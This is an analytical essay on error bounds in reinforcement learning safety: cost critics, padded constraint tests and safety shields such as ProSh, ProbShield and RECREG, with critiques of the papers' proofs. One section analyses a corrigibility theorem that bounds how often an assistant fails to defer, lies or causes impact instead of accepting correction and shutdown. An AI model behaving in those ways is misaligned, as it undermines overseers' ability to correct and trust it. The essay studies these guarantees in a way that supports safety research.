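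For the machine, the bound is nearly exact. If errors just above 0.193 make slow look better, the agent always runs slow and earns 4.785 instead of 8.475. This loss of 3.69 is close to the bound of 3.86. A single slow step reduces the return by only 0.386, but the agent repeats it for as long as the machine works. The possible loss jumps from zero to 3.69 as the error passes half the gap.

### Near ties between actions

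The action gap varies from state to state. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a larger gap makes choosing the wrong action less likely but increases the loss when it happens. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a precise version of this. In its most favourable case, the loss from one choice is at most twice the Q-error, and the loss is zero wherever a measure of the gap exceeds a threshold set by the estimation error.

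The average loss can therefore shrink faster than the error. Under a margin condition, the share of states with a gap between 0 and x is at most C · x^α. A greedy agent can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε, so its loss per choice, averaged over all the states, is at most 2ε · C · (2ε)^α. With α = 1, halving the error reduces this bound to a quarter of its size.

Near ties are riskier when the Q-function combines several goals. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) studies policies that maximise a patient's outcome minus a penalty for the harm rate, the probability that the patient does worse than under a reference treatment. Two treatments can have almost the same total even though one has better outcomes and harms more people. A learned policy can then choose the more harmful treatment with almost no loss in the total.

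Their theorem uses the margin condition to limit this excess harm. If R bounds the loss in the total, the bound on excess harm is proportional to R^(α/(α+1)), so when α = 1, R must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on harm. The theorem assumes that the harm estimates are accurate in every state. It also needs exact ties to have probability zero, which the stated margin condition doesn't guarantee because it only limits gaps above zero. If two treatments tie exactly but differ in harm, a policy can lose nothing in the total and still cause more harm than the theorem's optimal policy.

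### Testing a cost against a limit

Enforcing a cost limit also depends on the level of the estimates. Let ρ be a fixed risk budget and Q̂_c a cost critic with a sup-norm error of at most ε. A padded test allows an action only if

Q̂_c(s, a) + ε ≤ ρ

The true cost is at most the estimate plus ε, so no action with a true cost above ρ passes. An action with a true cost of at most ρ − 2ε has an estimate of at most ρ − ε, so it always passes. The test may block safe actions with true costs between ρ − 2ε and ρ.

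The true minimal cost of slow is 0.0478, so with a budget of 0.05 for the machine, slow is certain to pass the padded test only if ε is at most about 0.0011. That is less than a sixth of the error that suffices to rank the two actions, and reaching it takes about 44 times as many samples if the error falls as 1/√t. The unpadded test, Q̂_c(s, a) ≤ ρ, classifies both actions correctly once ε is below 0.0021, but the operator can be sure it excludes fast only if ε is known to be below 0.0122.

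The test still concerns only the lowest cost that the agent can achieve, and using it throughout training requires an anytime bound.

Padding can leave the agent with no permitted action. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for deterministic systems with a known model. Its filter replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the system in a safe set, according to a learned function of state and action. The paper assumes this function is within Δ of the correct one everywhere. Without padding, the system can violate its constraint by up to Δ. Padding the constraint by at least Δ prevents this as long as the filter always finds a permitted action.

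Guaranteeing that some action passes the test requires every safe state to have an action whose true value clears the limit by 2Δ. The estimate for that action is off by at most Δ, so it still clears the limit by at least Δ, and the action passes a test padded by Δ. The required margin is twice the error bound, as in the test on costs, where it is 2ε.

He and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated inverted pendulum, from 551 starting positions near the edge of the safe set. One learned controller stayed safe in 64% of runs on its own, 70% with an unpadded filter, 99% with a tightened constraint and 100% with the version designed to always leave a permitted action. A more flexible network in that last version reached only 97%. He and colleagues attribute the failures to the optimizer, which did not always find the best permitted action. The theorem does not account for this source of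 error.

### A cost exactly at the limit

Suppose an action's true cost equals the budget ρ, and its estimate after t steps is ρ + (−1)^t/t. The error tends to zero, but the unpadded test never stops alternating, allowing the action at odd t and blocking it at even t. Random noise has a similar effect, because the running average of independent outcomes crosses its true mean infinitely often with probability 1.

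This can happen if an engineer sets the machine's budget at the lowest achievable cost, 0.0478. Once the estimates are reasonably accurate, the test blocks fast. It also blocks slow whenever the estimate for slow is even slightly too high, which leaves the agent with no permitted action, however long it has trained.

Allowing the action "slow" doesn't break the limit in this example, since its true cost is within the budget. But the set of permitted actions never stops changing, so any policy that depends on it keeps changing too, and so does the target for a critic that evaluates the current policy.

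A proof that the permitted set eventually stops changing needs a margin m > 0 such that every true cost differs from the budget by at least m. Once the error stays below m, the unpadded test classifies every state-action pair correctly. A finite table has such a margin unless some true cost equals the budget. But the margin depends on the unknown true costs, so the operator can't calculate in advance when the test will become reliable.

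Padding the estimate with ε stops the switching by blocking the action. If the action's true cost equals the budget ρ and the error bound holds, Q̂_c + ε is at least ρ, so the action fails the test unless its estimate is too low by exactly ε. Under the same bound, an action whose true cost is below the budget by m passes permanently once ε stays at or below m/2.

### Errors that make actions look safe

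The padded test excludes unsafe actions as long as no estimate is more than ε below the true cost. Overestimates only cause it to block more safe actions. But taking the minimum in a cost critic's target makes underestimates more likely.

Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, bounds overestimates and underestimates separately for a reward critic. The maximum in the target is at least as large as the entry for an optimal action, so an underestimate can spread no faster than it would under one fixed optimal policy. An overestimate of any action, even an inferior one, can enter the target through the maximum. The guaranteed rate for overestimates is therefore the slowest over all sequences of policies, and is never faster than the rate for underestimates. Replacing rewards with negative costs turns the maximum into a minimum and swaps the two results,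 so underestimates have the slower guaranteed rate in a cost critic.

Lee's example has one state and two actions of equal value, with 90% of updates going to one action and 10% to the other. In a cost version, each action costs 0.01 per step, so both true costs are 0.1 at γ = 0.9. The common action's estimated cost starts at 0.9 and the rare action's at 0.06. With a step size of 0.05 and average updates, the common action's overestimate of 0.8 is gone after 69 updates, while the rare action's underestimate has shrunk only from 0.04 to 0.039.

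Both targets use the lower entry, which belongs to the rare action, so its underestimate sustains itself and spreads to the other entry. After 200 updates, the estimated cost is too low by 0.033 for the common action and by 0.036 for the rare one. Halving the rare action's error takes nearly 1,400 updates.

Lee's theorems concern mean errors with independent samples and a constant step size, so both bounds level off at a noise floor. In this example, the floor for the direction that the minimum favours is 163 times as high as the floor for the other direction. These are upper bounds, and Lee warns that they don't prove that the bias always occurs. Individual runs may not show the asymmetry. A valid sup-norm bound covers the bias, but an engineer who chooses ε from the usual scatter of the estimates may miss it.

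### A wrong reward or a changed environment

All these results assume that the agent acts in the environment it trained in, with the right reward. Now let Q* be the optimal Q-function of the problem the agent will face. Suppose that, for every pair, the expected rewards in that problem differ from those in training by at most ε_r, and the next-state distributions by at most ε_P in total variation. If true state values lie between 0 and V_max, changing the distribution changes the average next value by at most V_max · ε_P. Even when the next state's value is correct, the average target can therefore be off by ε_r + γ · V_max · ε_P. As with the estimated breakdown frequencies in the previous section, dividing this by 1 − γ bounds the distance between the two optimal Q-functions. Adding the error from training gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

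‖Q_t − Q*‖∞ ≤ ε(t, δ) + (ε_r + γ · V_max · ε_P)/(1 − γ)

More training reduces only the first term. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a similar bound on the loss of an agent that plans one step ahead with an approximate model. In that bound, the term for the model's error also remains when the value estimates are perfect.

For the older machines that break with probability 0.05 when run fast, ε_P is 0.03, and with V_max = 10 the extra term is 2.7. The actual error is 1.58 for fast and 1.41 for slow. Both entries are too high by similar amounts, so fast still correctly ranks first. The half-gap rule can't establish this because it allows for errors in opposite directions. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) instead uses a bound on the shift to discard actions. If values in an approximate model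 and the true environment differ by at most c, every optimal action has a model value within 2c of the best, so the agent can discard the rest. For the older machines, c = 1.58 is too large to discard either action.

A wrong reward can reverse the ranking of actions. If each fast run causes 0.5 of wear that the reward leaves out, always running fast is worth only 4.24, less than the 4.785 from always running slow. The learned values still converge to 8.475 for fast and 8.089 for slow, so the agent always chooses fast and gets about 0.55 less than it would by always running slow.

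A cost test can fail as well. With a budget of 0.07, a perfectly trained critic allows the action fast because its minimal cost is 0.062, but on an older machine the true minimal cost is 0.091. The breakdown argument from the previous section bounds the shift in cost by 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3. Adding a margin of 0.3 to the critic's estimates would block every action, although the actual shift is only 0.029. To set a useful margin, the engineer needs to know more about how the machines have changed.

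### Error terms and utility gaps in a corrigibility theorem

A similar argument can limit how often a whole policy misbehaves. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies it to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. In a single round, an assistant sends a message to a human and then acts directly, waits for approval or shuts itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts: deference, keeping the off-switch working, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness for the task. Write w₁ > w₂ > … > w₅ > 0 for the weights, B for the largest size of the task utility and c for the smallest non-zero impact. Three gaps then measure how much better correct behaviour is, even in the worst case for the other parts:

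- Waiting instead of acting or shutting off: G₁ = 2w₁ − 2w₃ − w₄ − 2Bw₅
- Telling the truth instead of lying: G₂ = 2w₃ − w₄ − 2Bw₅
- Having no impact instead of some: G₃ = c · w₄ − 2Bw₅

If all three are positive, Nayebi's Theorem 2 states that

P(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) · (1/G₁ + 1/G₂ + 1/G₃)

A failure is any of the three kinds of wrong behaviour. The model error ε_model is the largest error in the learned utility over all possible histories of the round. The control error ε_ctrl is the most by which any other policy could exceed the assistant's policy in true utility.

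To see why, suppose the assistant fails to wait with probability P. Replacing those choices with waiting raises its expected true utility by at least P · G₁. By assumption, no change can raise it by more than ε_ctrl, so P is at most ε_ctrl/G₁. The same argument covers lies and impact, and by the union bound, the probability of at least one of the three failures is at most the sum of their bounds.

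This argument never uses ε_model, so the theorem doesn't need its model term. That term would matter if the control error were measured by the learned utility, which is what the assistant optimises. If a policy's learned utility is within ε̂ of the maximum, its true utility is within ε̂ + 2ε_model of the maximum, and this sum can replace the theorem's error term.

For example, if the weights are 16, 8, 7, 6 and 1, with B = 1 and c = 0.5, the gaps are 10, 6 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the theorem limits the failure probability to 6.3%, the direct argument to 1.3%, and the version with the learned utility to 3.8%. Most of each figure comes from the smallest gap. Errors of 0.01 are very small here, because the total utility can range from −38 to 24.

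The theorem assumes bounds on both errors rather than deriving them from training. Nayebi's abstract describes the parts as learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a bound for every history. As with the machine's overload action, an error of 0.88 in one history out of 10,000 hardly affects the average. If that error were in the estimate of deference, which has a weight of 16, the total utility for that history would be off by about 14, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The proof also assumes that waiting keeps the off-switch working and that a truthful message with no impact is always available. Nayebi describes learning the five parts accurately as the remaining challenge, one of data coverage and generalization.

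A version for several rounds has a stricter condition. A correct choice now might lead to lower utility later, so each gap must exceed 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where B_max bounds the size of the utility in one round. But no gap can exceed 2B_max, so the condition can't be met when γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.9, the required gap is nine times the largest possible one. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights can't solve this and suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping every round equally doesn't help, since it limits the gain from a correct choice as much as the later losses.

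Even when γ is small enough, the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds. A discounted objective gives little weight to late failures, so a nearly optimal policy can still fail often in late rounds. The bound therefore multiplies the error by the sum of 1/γ^t over all rounds, which is about 73,000 for ten rounds at γ = 0.3.

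## Safety shields that rely on a learned cost function

A shield checks each action that an agent proposes and substitutes an action from a backup policy if the estimated risk is too high. The estimate usually comes from a cost critic. If the critic estimates the minimal cost, a fixed limit on each action doesn't limit the total cost. With a limit of 0.07, the machine's agent can run fast at every step, for a total expected cost of 0.169.

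Srinivasan and colleagues use a critic that evaluates the same policy it restricts. Their proof assumes this critic is accurate. The policy's failure probability is an average of the failure probabilities of the actions it takes, so if none of those exceeds ρ, the average can't either. A critic error of Δ would raise the limit only to ρ + Δ, without the factor 1/(1 − γ). But this error is measured against the true values of the restricted policy, and those values can change whenever the critic does.

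In a 2022 proof for a shield with bounded error, the chance of a mistake at each step is at most δ, so the agent is still safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i. At δ = 0.001, this minimum is about 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and nearly zero after 10,000. The formula allows for a new chance of error at every step, but if a sup-norm bound holds for a frozen table at one step, it holds at every step.

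### A budget that passes from state to state

One way to limit the total risk is to give the agent a risk budget that it carries from state to state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this for environments in which the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. In its method, ProbShield, the agent chooses how to act and assigns a risk level between 0 and 1 to every possible next state. The average of these levels must not exceed the current level, and unsafe states always have level 1. The level therefore never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. As with the gambler's capital in the betting argument, this bound holds for the whole run at once.

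Suppose again that the machine can idle for a step without risk, and that the agent may break it with probability at most 0.05. A fast run breaks the machine in 2% of cases, and a broken machine has level 1. If the machine still works after the run, its level can be at most (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.0306. A second fast run lowers this to 0.0108, and two slow runs then lower it to 0.0009. After that, the agent can only idle, apart from very rare runs. The four runs together break the machine with probability 0.049.

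The levels also have a lower limit, because a state can't have less risk than the safest policy faces there. ProbShield computes an upper bound on this minimal risk. Ordinary value iteration from zero gives only a lower bound, so the designer must use a variant that approaches the solution from above. Applying the Bellman operator to the upper bounds must not raise any of them. This condition guarantees that the agent always has a permitted choice. If the bounds are too high, the agent loses reward but remains safe.

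ProSh, the method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that blends an agent's choices with those of a safer policy, doesn't require known probabilities. It relies on a critic Q_b that estimates the minimal discounted cost, and its budget x is the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. With γ_c for the cost discount factor, one step works as follows:

1. For each action a, the agent proposes a probability p_a and an allowance y_a, the amount of expected cost to set aside for that action. The shield raises any allowance below Q_b(s, a) to Q_b(s, a).
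2. If the average allowance Σ p_a · y_a is at most x, the proposal stands. Otherwise, the shield switches to the action with the lowest estimated cost with probability λ = (Σ p_a · y_a − x)/(Σ p_a · y_a − min Q_b), which brings the average down to x.
3. After action a leads to state s′, the new budget is x′ = (y_a − Q_b(s, a))/γ_c + min over a′ of Q_b(s′, a′).

If the budget is below even the lowest estimate, the shield always takes the backup action and assigns it the whole budget.

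Suppose the original machine, which cannot idle, has an exact critic. Let x be 0.055, and suppose the agent wants to run fast. Running fast requires an allowance of at least 0.0622, so λ is 0.5 and the shield runs the machine slowly half the time. The next budget for a working machine is 0.0478, which permits only slow running. The expected cost is exactly 0.055.

### The cost of critic errors

The budget update uses the critic in place of the unknown probabilities. After action a, the immediate cost plus the discounted average of the next budgets is

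c(s, a) + γ_c · E[x′] = y_a + [ c(s, a) + γ_c · E[min over a′ of Q_b(s′, a′)] − Q_b(s, a) ]

The left side is what the agent spends now plus what it may still spend later, and y_a is what it set aside. The expression in square brackets is the average target minus the table entry. For an exact critic it is zero. Let Δ_b be the critic's sup-norm error. The entry can then be off by Δ_b and the target by γ_c · Δ_b, so each step can add up to (1 + γ_c) · Δ_b to the budget. Adding these amounts over the discounted future and rounding 1 + γ_c up to 2 gives the paper's Theorem 1:

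expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ_b/(1 − γ_c)

where x₀ is the starting budget, which must be at least the lowest estimated cost in the first state. The proof holds for any main policy, including one that tries to exploit the critic's errors.

An error of half the cost gap, Δ_b = 0.0072, gives a slack of 0.144, three times the machine's minimal cost. With a starting budget of 0.055, the theorem guarantees a cost of at most 0.199. This bound rules out nothing, since always running fast has a cost of only 0.169.

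The agent can incur that cost. If the critic underestimates fast and overestimates slow, each by half the gap, both estimates are 0.055. Fast then passes the test and the next budget is again 0.055, so the agent can run fast forever. Its cost exceeds the budget by 0.114. If both errors are half as large, the estimates are 0.0586 for fast and 0.0514 for slow. The same budget now allows half a fast run on average, and the true cost is again 0.055. As with the greedy policy in the previous section, a small change in error determines whether the agent makes a mistake once or at every step.

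Only positive values of the bracket add to the budget. If no entry of Q_b is below its own average target, the expected cost never exceeds x₀, however inaccurate the critic is otherwise. ProbShield's table of upper bounds has this property. An upper bound without this property isn't enough, because a table that is exact in one state and much too high in the next would give the agent a larger budget in the second state than it had set aside.

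The ProSh paper states the slack in four different ways.

| Place in the paper | Slack beyond x₀ | Machine, Δ_b = 0.0072 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | 2Δ_b/(1 − γ_c) | 0.144 |
| Theorem 4, on the learning algorithm | 2γ_c · Δ_b/(1 − γ_c) | 0.130 |
| Summary of the theory | Δ_b/(1 − γ_c) | 0.072 |
| Remark 1, on vanishing errors | γ_c · Δ_b/(1 − γ_c) | 0.065 |

The excess of 0.114 on the machine contradicts the two smallest values. The starting budget also differs, with x₀ in the main text and x₀/γ_c in the appendix, because the formal definitions store γ_c · x instead of x. The algorithm sets the stored number to the cost limit minus a margin. Without a margin, the expected cost could therefore reach 1/γ_c times the limit even with a perfect critic. The excess would be 11% at γ_c = 0.9 but only 0.5% at the paper's experimental value of 0.995.

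### Adding a high-probability bound

If an engineer freezes the critic after a number of steps t chosen in advance and then deploys the shielded agent, a fixed-time bound on the critic's error is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ over training, the deployed agent's expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2ε(t, δ)/(1 − γ_c)

By the earlier calculation with Bernstein's inequality, it takes about 280,000 fast runs to guarantee an error of 0.0072 at δ = 0.05. To reduce the slack to a tenth of the machine's minimal cost, the error must fall to 0.00024, which takes about 900 times as many runs. The engineer would have to run the machine fast about 250 million times and break it about five million times.

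An agent that uses the shield while training needs an anytime bound. ProSh updates its critic within episodes, so the table may change between when the agent's budget is set and when the agent uses it, whereas Theorem 1 assumes a single table. If every table during the episode has an error of at most ε and x₀ is at least the true minimal cost, repeating the argument gives a slack of at most 3ε/(1 − γ_c). The extra ε covers cases where an update raises the lowest estimate above the budget.

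These bounds hold only in training runs where the error bound holds. Averaging over all training runs can add as much as δ · C_max to the expected cost, where C_max is the largest possible discounted cost. For the machine, C_max is 1, so δ = 0.05 can add as much as 0.05, which is more than the minimal cost. A useful guarantee on the average over all runs needs a much smaller δ.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say their bound always holds during training, but Δ_b is unknown and may be large at first. If the critic starts at zero, any budget permits fast running at every step. As future work, they suggest a risk margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy. Such a margin could be based on a computable anytime bound, but it would block almost everything at first.

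### Whether the critic's error vanishes

Remark 1 in the ProSh paper lists three cases in which Δ_b tends to zero. For the tabular case, it cites Watkins and Dayan. Their theorem gives this result if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair, but a shield can prevent that by blocking actions.

For neural networks, the remark concerns over-parameterised networks that stay close to their initial weights while training error goes to zero. It cites *Flambe*, which is on representation learning for low-rank decision processes, and *Bellman Error is a Good Proxy for Value Error*. Neither title refers to the convergence of deep Q-learning. The conditions resemble those in the theorem by Xu and colleagues on two-layer critics, but that theorem bounds an average error for the current policy. Theorem 1 needs a bound on the largest error relative to the minimal cost, which can be far above the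 average for a rare action such as overload.

The third case is fitted Q-iteration on a fixed dataset, with a guarantee of order 1/√n for n samples. The remark cites *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* and describes the setting as agnostic, which normally means without realizability, so an approximation error can remain however large n is. A generalization bound also limits only the gap between performance on the data and on new samples, and a function can do equally badly on both. So of the three cases, only the tabular one clearly supports the premise of Theorem 1.

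### ProSh in experiments

In experiments with neural networks, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined ProSh with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains two critic networks. They compared this combination with five other methods on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, running each method with three random seeds. In two tasks a robot must run or hop without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other four a robot must navigate without leaving an area or touching hazards. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

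| Task | Cost limit | Reported cost of ProSh |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, Hopper | 10 | Below the limit throughout |
| Point Circle, Car Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps |
| Point Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average |
| Car Goal | 5 | Above the limit only when the standard deviation is included |

Methods that add a learned cost penalty to the reward exceeded the limits in most tasks. PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, kept costs low more consistently than ProSh but usually earned less reward, and very little in the two goal tasks. On Hopper, it was safe and earned the most reward.

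The paper doesn't report Δ_b, so these results don't show how much of the safety comes from the theorem. With γ_c = 0.995, the slack is 400 times Δ_b. The highest cost limit is 10, and discounted costs in these tasks can range up to 200. To keep the slack below 10, a neural critic would need a sup-norm error below 0.025, which is 0.0125% of that range.

A separate theorem covers exploration noise. If the agent follows the shielded policy with probability 1 − ξ and some other policy with probability ξ, the expected cost rises by at most

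ξ · c_max/((1 − γ_c) · (1 − (1 − ξ) · γ_c))

where c_max is the largest cost of one step. With the experiments' discount factor and ξ = 0.01, this is about 134. The experiments add Gaussian noise to the actions, which changes almost all of them slightly instead of replacing a few. For noise of this kind ξ is 1, and the formula gives 200, the largest possible cost.

Two printed implementation formulas conflict with the theory. The shield's definition raises an allowance to at least Q_b(s, a), but the implementation formula takes the smaller of the two, which would let an agent set aside nothing for any action. The printed loss for the backup policy also rewards higher estimated cost. Both are probably misprints, but someone checking the shield would have to look at the code.

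### Mean cost and the chance of a violation

ProSh limits the mean discounted cost per episode. In the tasks with a limit of 10, the agent could meet it with a cost of 10 in every episode, or with a cost of 200 in one episode out of 20 and no cost in the other 19. By Markov's inequality, the discounted cost can reach 100 in at most 10% of episodes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues see limiting only the mean as an advantage. In their introductory example, the best policy under a mean limit of 0.5 takes a risky action half the time, and a shield that judged each action separately would block that action.

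Because of discounting, a policy can have a low expected cost even if it is certain to lead to failure. Always running the machine slow has an expected discounted cost of only 0.0478, yet the machine is certain to break eventually.

ProbShield instead limits the probability that a violation ever happens. Late violations count as much as early ones, and a run with a hundred violations counts the same as a run with one. If the machine cannot idle, no policy can keep this probability below 1, so the agent can limit the risk only over a fixed number of steps.

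### Risk budgets that add up

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also limits the probability of ever violating a rule, but does not always require known dynamics. The rules may depend on the past, as long as a finite automaton can recognise every violation. For example, in the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Adding the automaton's current state to the environment's state reduces enforcing such a rule to the simpler problem of avoiding unsafe states.

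RECREG trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At step t, the shield permits the task policy's action only if taking that action and then following the backup policy forever leads to an unsafe state with probability below ρ_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The budgets ρ_t must add up to at most the total allowed risk ρ. One choice is ρ_t = 6ρ/(π²(t + 1)²), which divides ρ among the steps just as the union bound over time divided δ.

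For the machine with an idle action and ρ = 0.05, the first three budgets are 0.0304, 0.0076 and 0.0034. The agent can run fast once and slow once, and must then idle forever. It uses only about half of the permitted risk, because the budgets are fixed and unused risk doesn't carry over to later steps.

RECREG's Theorem 1 states that the shielded agent violates the rule with probability at most ρ if the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ρ. The proof misses a case. Take ρ = 0.05 and a run of 100 steps, with ρ_t = 0.0005. Let the first step carry an unavoidable risk of 0.049, and let each later action of the task policy carry a risk of 0.00049, while the backup policy has no further risk. The shield hands the first step to the backup policy because the risk exceeds ρ₀, and then permits all 99 later actions. The total risk is

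1 − 0.951 × 0.99951⁹⁹ ≈ 0.094

which is almost twice the limit. The proof adds up the budgets of the task policy's actions but leaves out the risk from backup steps before the first of them. Including it gives a bound of 2ρ. To get back to ρ, the designer can require that the backup policy's initial risk and the sum of the budgets together stay within ρ.

For practical use, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a less wasteful rule. The agent starts with the whole budget, subtracts only the immediate risk of violation at each step, and rescales the rest for the case where no violation occurs. On the machine with an idle action, this rule permits the same four runs as ProbShield. But the budgets it assigns to the steps add up to more than ρ, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover them.

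The rule can fail if a violation becomes inevitable before it happens. Suppose each step of driving near an obstacle has a 4% chance of leaving a car too close to stop in time, and the car then crashes on the next step. If "immediate" means at the next step, the immediate risk is zero and the budget stays at 5%, so the shield permits the same action again. After 100 of these steps, the chance of a crash is 98%. ProbShield avoids this because a state from which a crash is certain must have level 1.

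### Known, estimated and directly learned risks

RECREG's shield has three modes for obtaining the risk of an action. In exact mode, the designer knows the transition probabilities and computes the risk from them. In model-based mode, the agent estimates these probabilities from the transitions it observes, then computes the risk over a finite horizon of H steps. In model-free mode, the agent learns tables of finite-horizon risk directly. Both learning modes depend on the assumption that any action whose long-run risk is too high also has too high a risk within H steps.

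In model-based mode, Theorem 2 requires enough visits to every state-action pair to bring all estimated probabilities within ε/H of the true ones in total variation. The shield then permits an action only if its estimated risk is at most ρ_t − ε. The theorem assigns each step a failure probability of δ_t = 2δ and guarantees overall safety with probability at least 1 − Σδ_t. With a constant δ_t, this bound reaches zero after 50 steps at δ = 0.01, and the sum diverges over an infinite run.

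If the model is frozen and the shield computes the risk exactly from it, the proof supports a stronger conclusion: the guarantee holds at all steps together with probability at least 1 − δ. Half of δ_t covers the event that some estimated probability is too inaccurate. This event concerns all state-action pairs at once, so with a frozen model it needs to be counted only once.

The other half covers the error from estimating the risk with simulated runs. Because each step draws new runs, the designer needs failure probabilities with a finite sum, such as 6δ/(π²(t + 1)²). The number of runs grows only logarithmically as the failure probability shrinks, so at δ = 0.01 it rises about 3.4-fold between the first step and the thousandth. If the agent keeps updating the model, the guarantee for the estimated probabilities must also hold at all times.

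The shrinking budgets are harder to meet because ε must be smaller than ρ_t. Since ρ_t falls as 1/t², the required number of visits grows as t⁴. Letting the task policy act for twice as many steps therefore takes about 16 times as much data. With a fixed amount of data, ρ_t eventually falls below ε and the backup policy acts from then on, so the agent remains safe but stops pursuing its task.

The proof also gives explicit visit counts. For the machine with an idle action, H = 1, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, each pair needs about 440,000 visits. The fast runs alone would break about 8,800 machines, and the theorem doesn't limit how many machines break while the agent collects these data.

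### Safety with probability 1

Under Theorem 3, in all three modes, the task policy's Q-table converges with probability 1 to the best values that the risk budgets allow, and the deployed policy meets the safety constraint with probability 1. The constraint itself permits a violation with probability ρ in each run. The probability of 1 is the probability that training leads to a policy that meets this constraint.

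In exact mode, the shield's test is correct from the start, so the guarantee applies throughout training, with ρ corrected to 2ρ. In the learning modes, the proof shows only that the test for each state-action pair is correct from some finite time onwards. That time is random, and the theorem doesn't bound it. Before then, the shield may permit actions with any level of risk. If an action's true risk exactly equals a budget, the test's result may never settle (see the previous section).

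The proof also requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, a condition the theorem does not list. It starts the backup policy's table at zero, which avoids the false solutions that undiscounted costs allowed in the earlier idling example. But if the model-free risk tables also start at zero, every action passes the shield at first.

A finite-time bound on the error of these risk tables would give a stronger guarantee. If their sup-norm error is at most ε at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, then with the same probability, the padded test from the previous section keeps the true risk of every permitted action within its budget throughout training. Theorem 3 does not give such an ε. The risk must also refer to the backup policy currently in use, which changes while its own table is still being learned.

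### RECREG in experiments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the tabular version on grid worlds and similar small environments, with ten random seeds. The agent reached the target safety probability in almost all cases, whether it learned the model or learned the risk directly. It fell short mainly in larger state spaces, where it had more to estimate and explore. Seven other methods were less consistent, and some that met the targets earned less reward.

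They also compared the exact mode with ProbShield. Neither has to learn the dynamics in this comparison, so critic error plays no part.

| Environment | Target safety | Safety, RECREG | Safety, ProbShield | Return, RECREG | Return, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.96 | 0.951 ± 0.009 | 0.990 ± 0.005 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| BridgeCrossing | 0.95 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.978 ± 0.011 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
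| ColourBombV2 | 0.99 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 0.985 ± 0.006 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 0.993 ± 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four environments. ProbShield has to choose both an action and a risk level for every possible next state, which makes learning harder. In MediaStreaming, RECREG's measured safety was 0.951 against a target of 0.96. If this average covers the last 100 episodes of ten runs, as in the main experiments, the agent had about 49 violations, while the target allows 40. An agent exactly at the target would have at least 49 about 9% of the time. ProbShield fell short by 0.005 in ColourBombV2 even though its guarantee has no slack. Sampling noise could therefore explain both shortfalls, but RECREG's budget rule could also have caused a small real excess of violations in MediaStreaming.

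For large problems, RECREG estimates risk by simulating the future with DreamerV3, a neural network that learns a model of the environment. On Seaquest, with five seeds and two rules, it earned higher returns than the other methods and had a low rate of violations. The risk budget was 0.01 at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the budgets can add up to 270. Theorem 1 would require a total well below 1, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the budgets freely gives up the theorem's guarantee.

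## Exploration that the bounds require and safety rules restrict

A shield can rely on a learned critic only if the critic's errors are small enough, including its errors about actions the shield blocks. But the critic learns from the actions the agent takes, which leads to a conflict:

1. A table that starts without knowledge of the environment is sure to converge to the true values everywhere only if the agent keeps trying every state-action pair.
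2. A working shield stops the agent from trying some pairs.
3. So under a working shield, the convergence theorem no longer applies to the critic, and the shield's safety proof loses its premise.

The convergence proof for RECREG by Goodall and Belardinelli requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, but the algorithm replaces some of the actions that would produce those visits. When the shield rejects an action, the algorithm updates that action's entry in the task policy's table towards zero without executing it. Zero is correct by definition because the proof looks for the best policy among permitted actions. The cost table has no value that is correct by definition, because an action's true risk depends on the environment.

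The second step of the argument doesn't hold for every shield. In the earlier example with a budget of 0.055, ProSh lets the agent run the machine fast on the first step of half its episodes, so the agent never stops trying that action. The conflict is strict only when a shield blocks an action outright.

### The number of broken machines

As calculated earlier, guaranteeing an error below half the cost gap takes about 280,000 fast runs. Those runs break about 5,600 machines, which is the harm the bound is meant to prevent.

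Running a less dangerous action doesn't necessarily help. For a small failure probability p, estimating p to within η takes about 2p · log(2/δ)/η² runs, if we ignore the smaller term in Bernstein's inequality. Multiplying by p gives the number of failures:

failures ≈ 2 · log(2/δ)/(η/p)²

For a given δ, the number of failures needed depends only on the relative error η/p. For the machine, the relative error is 0.00072/0.02 = 3.6%, which requires about 5,700 failures at δ = 0.05. If failures were a thousand times rarer, the same relative error would still require about 5,700 failures, but observing them would take a thousand times as many runs.

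Weaker claims require fewer runs. About 2,000 runs of each action are enough to show that fast fails more often than slow, and these runs break about 50 machines.

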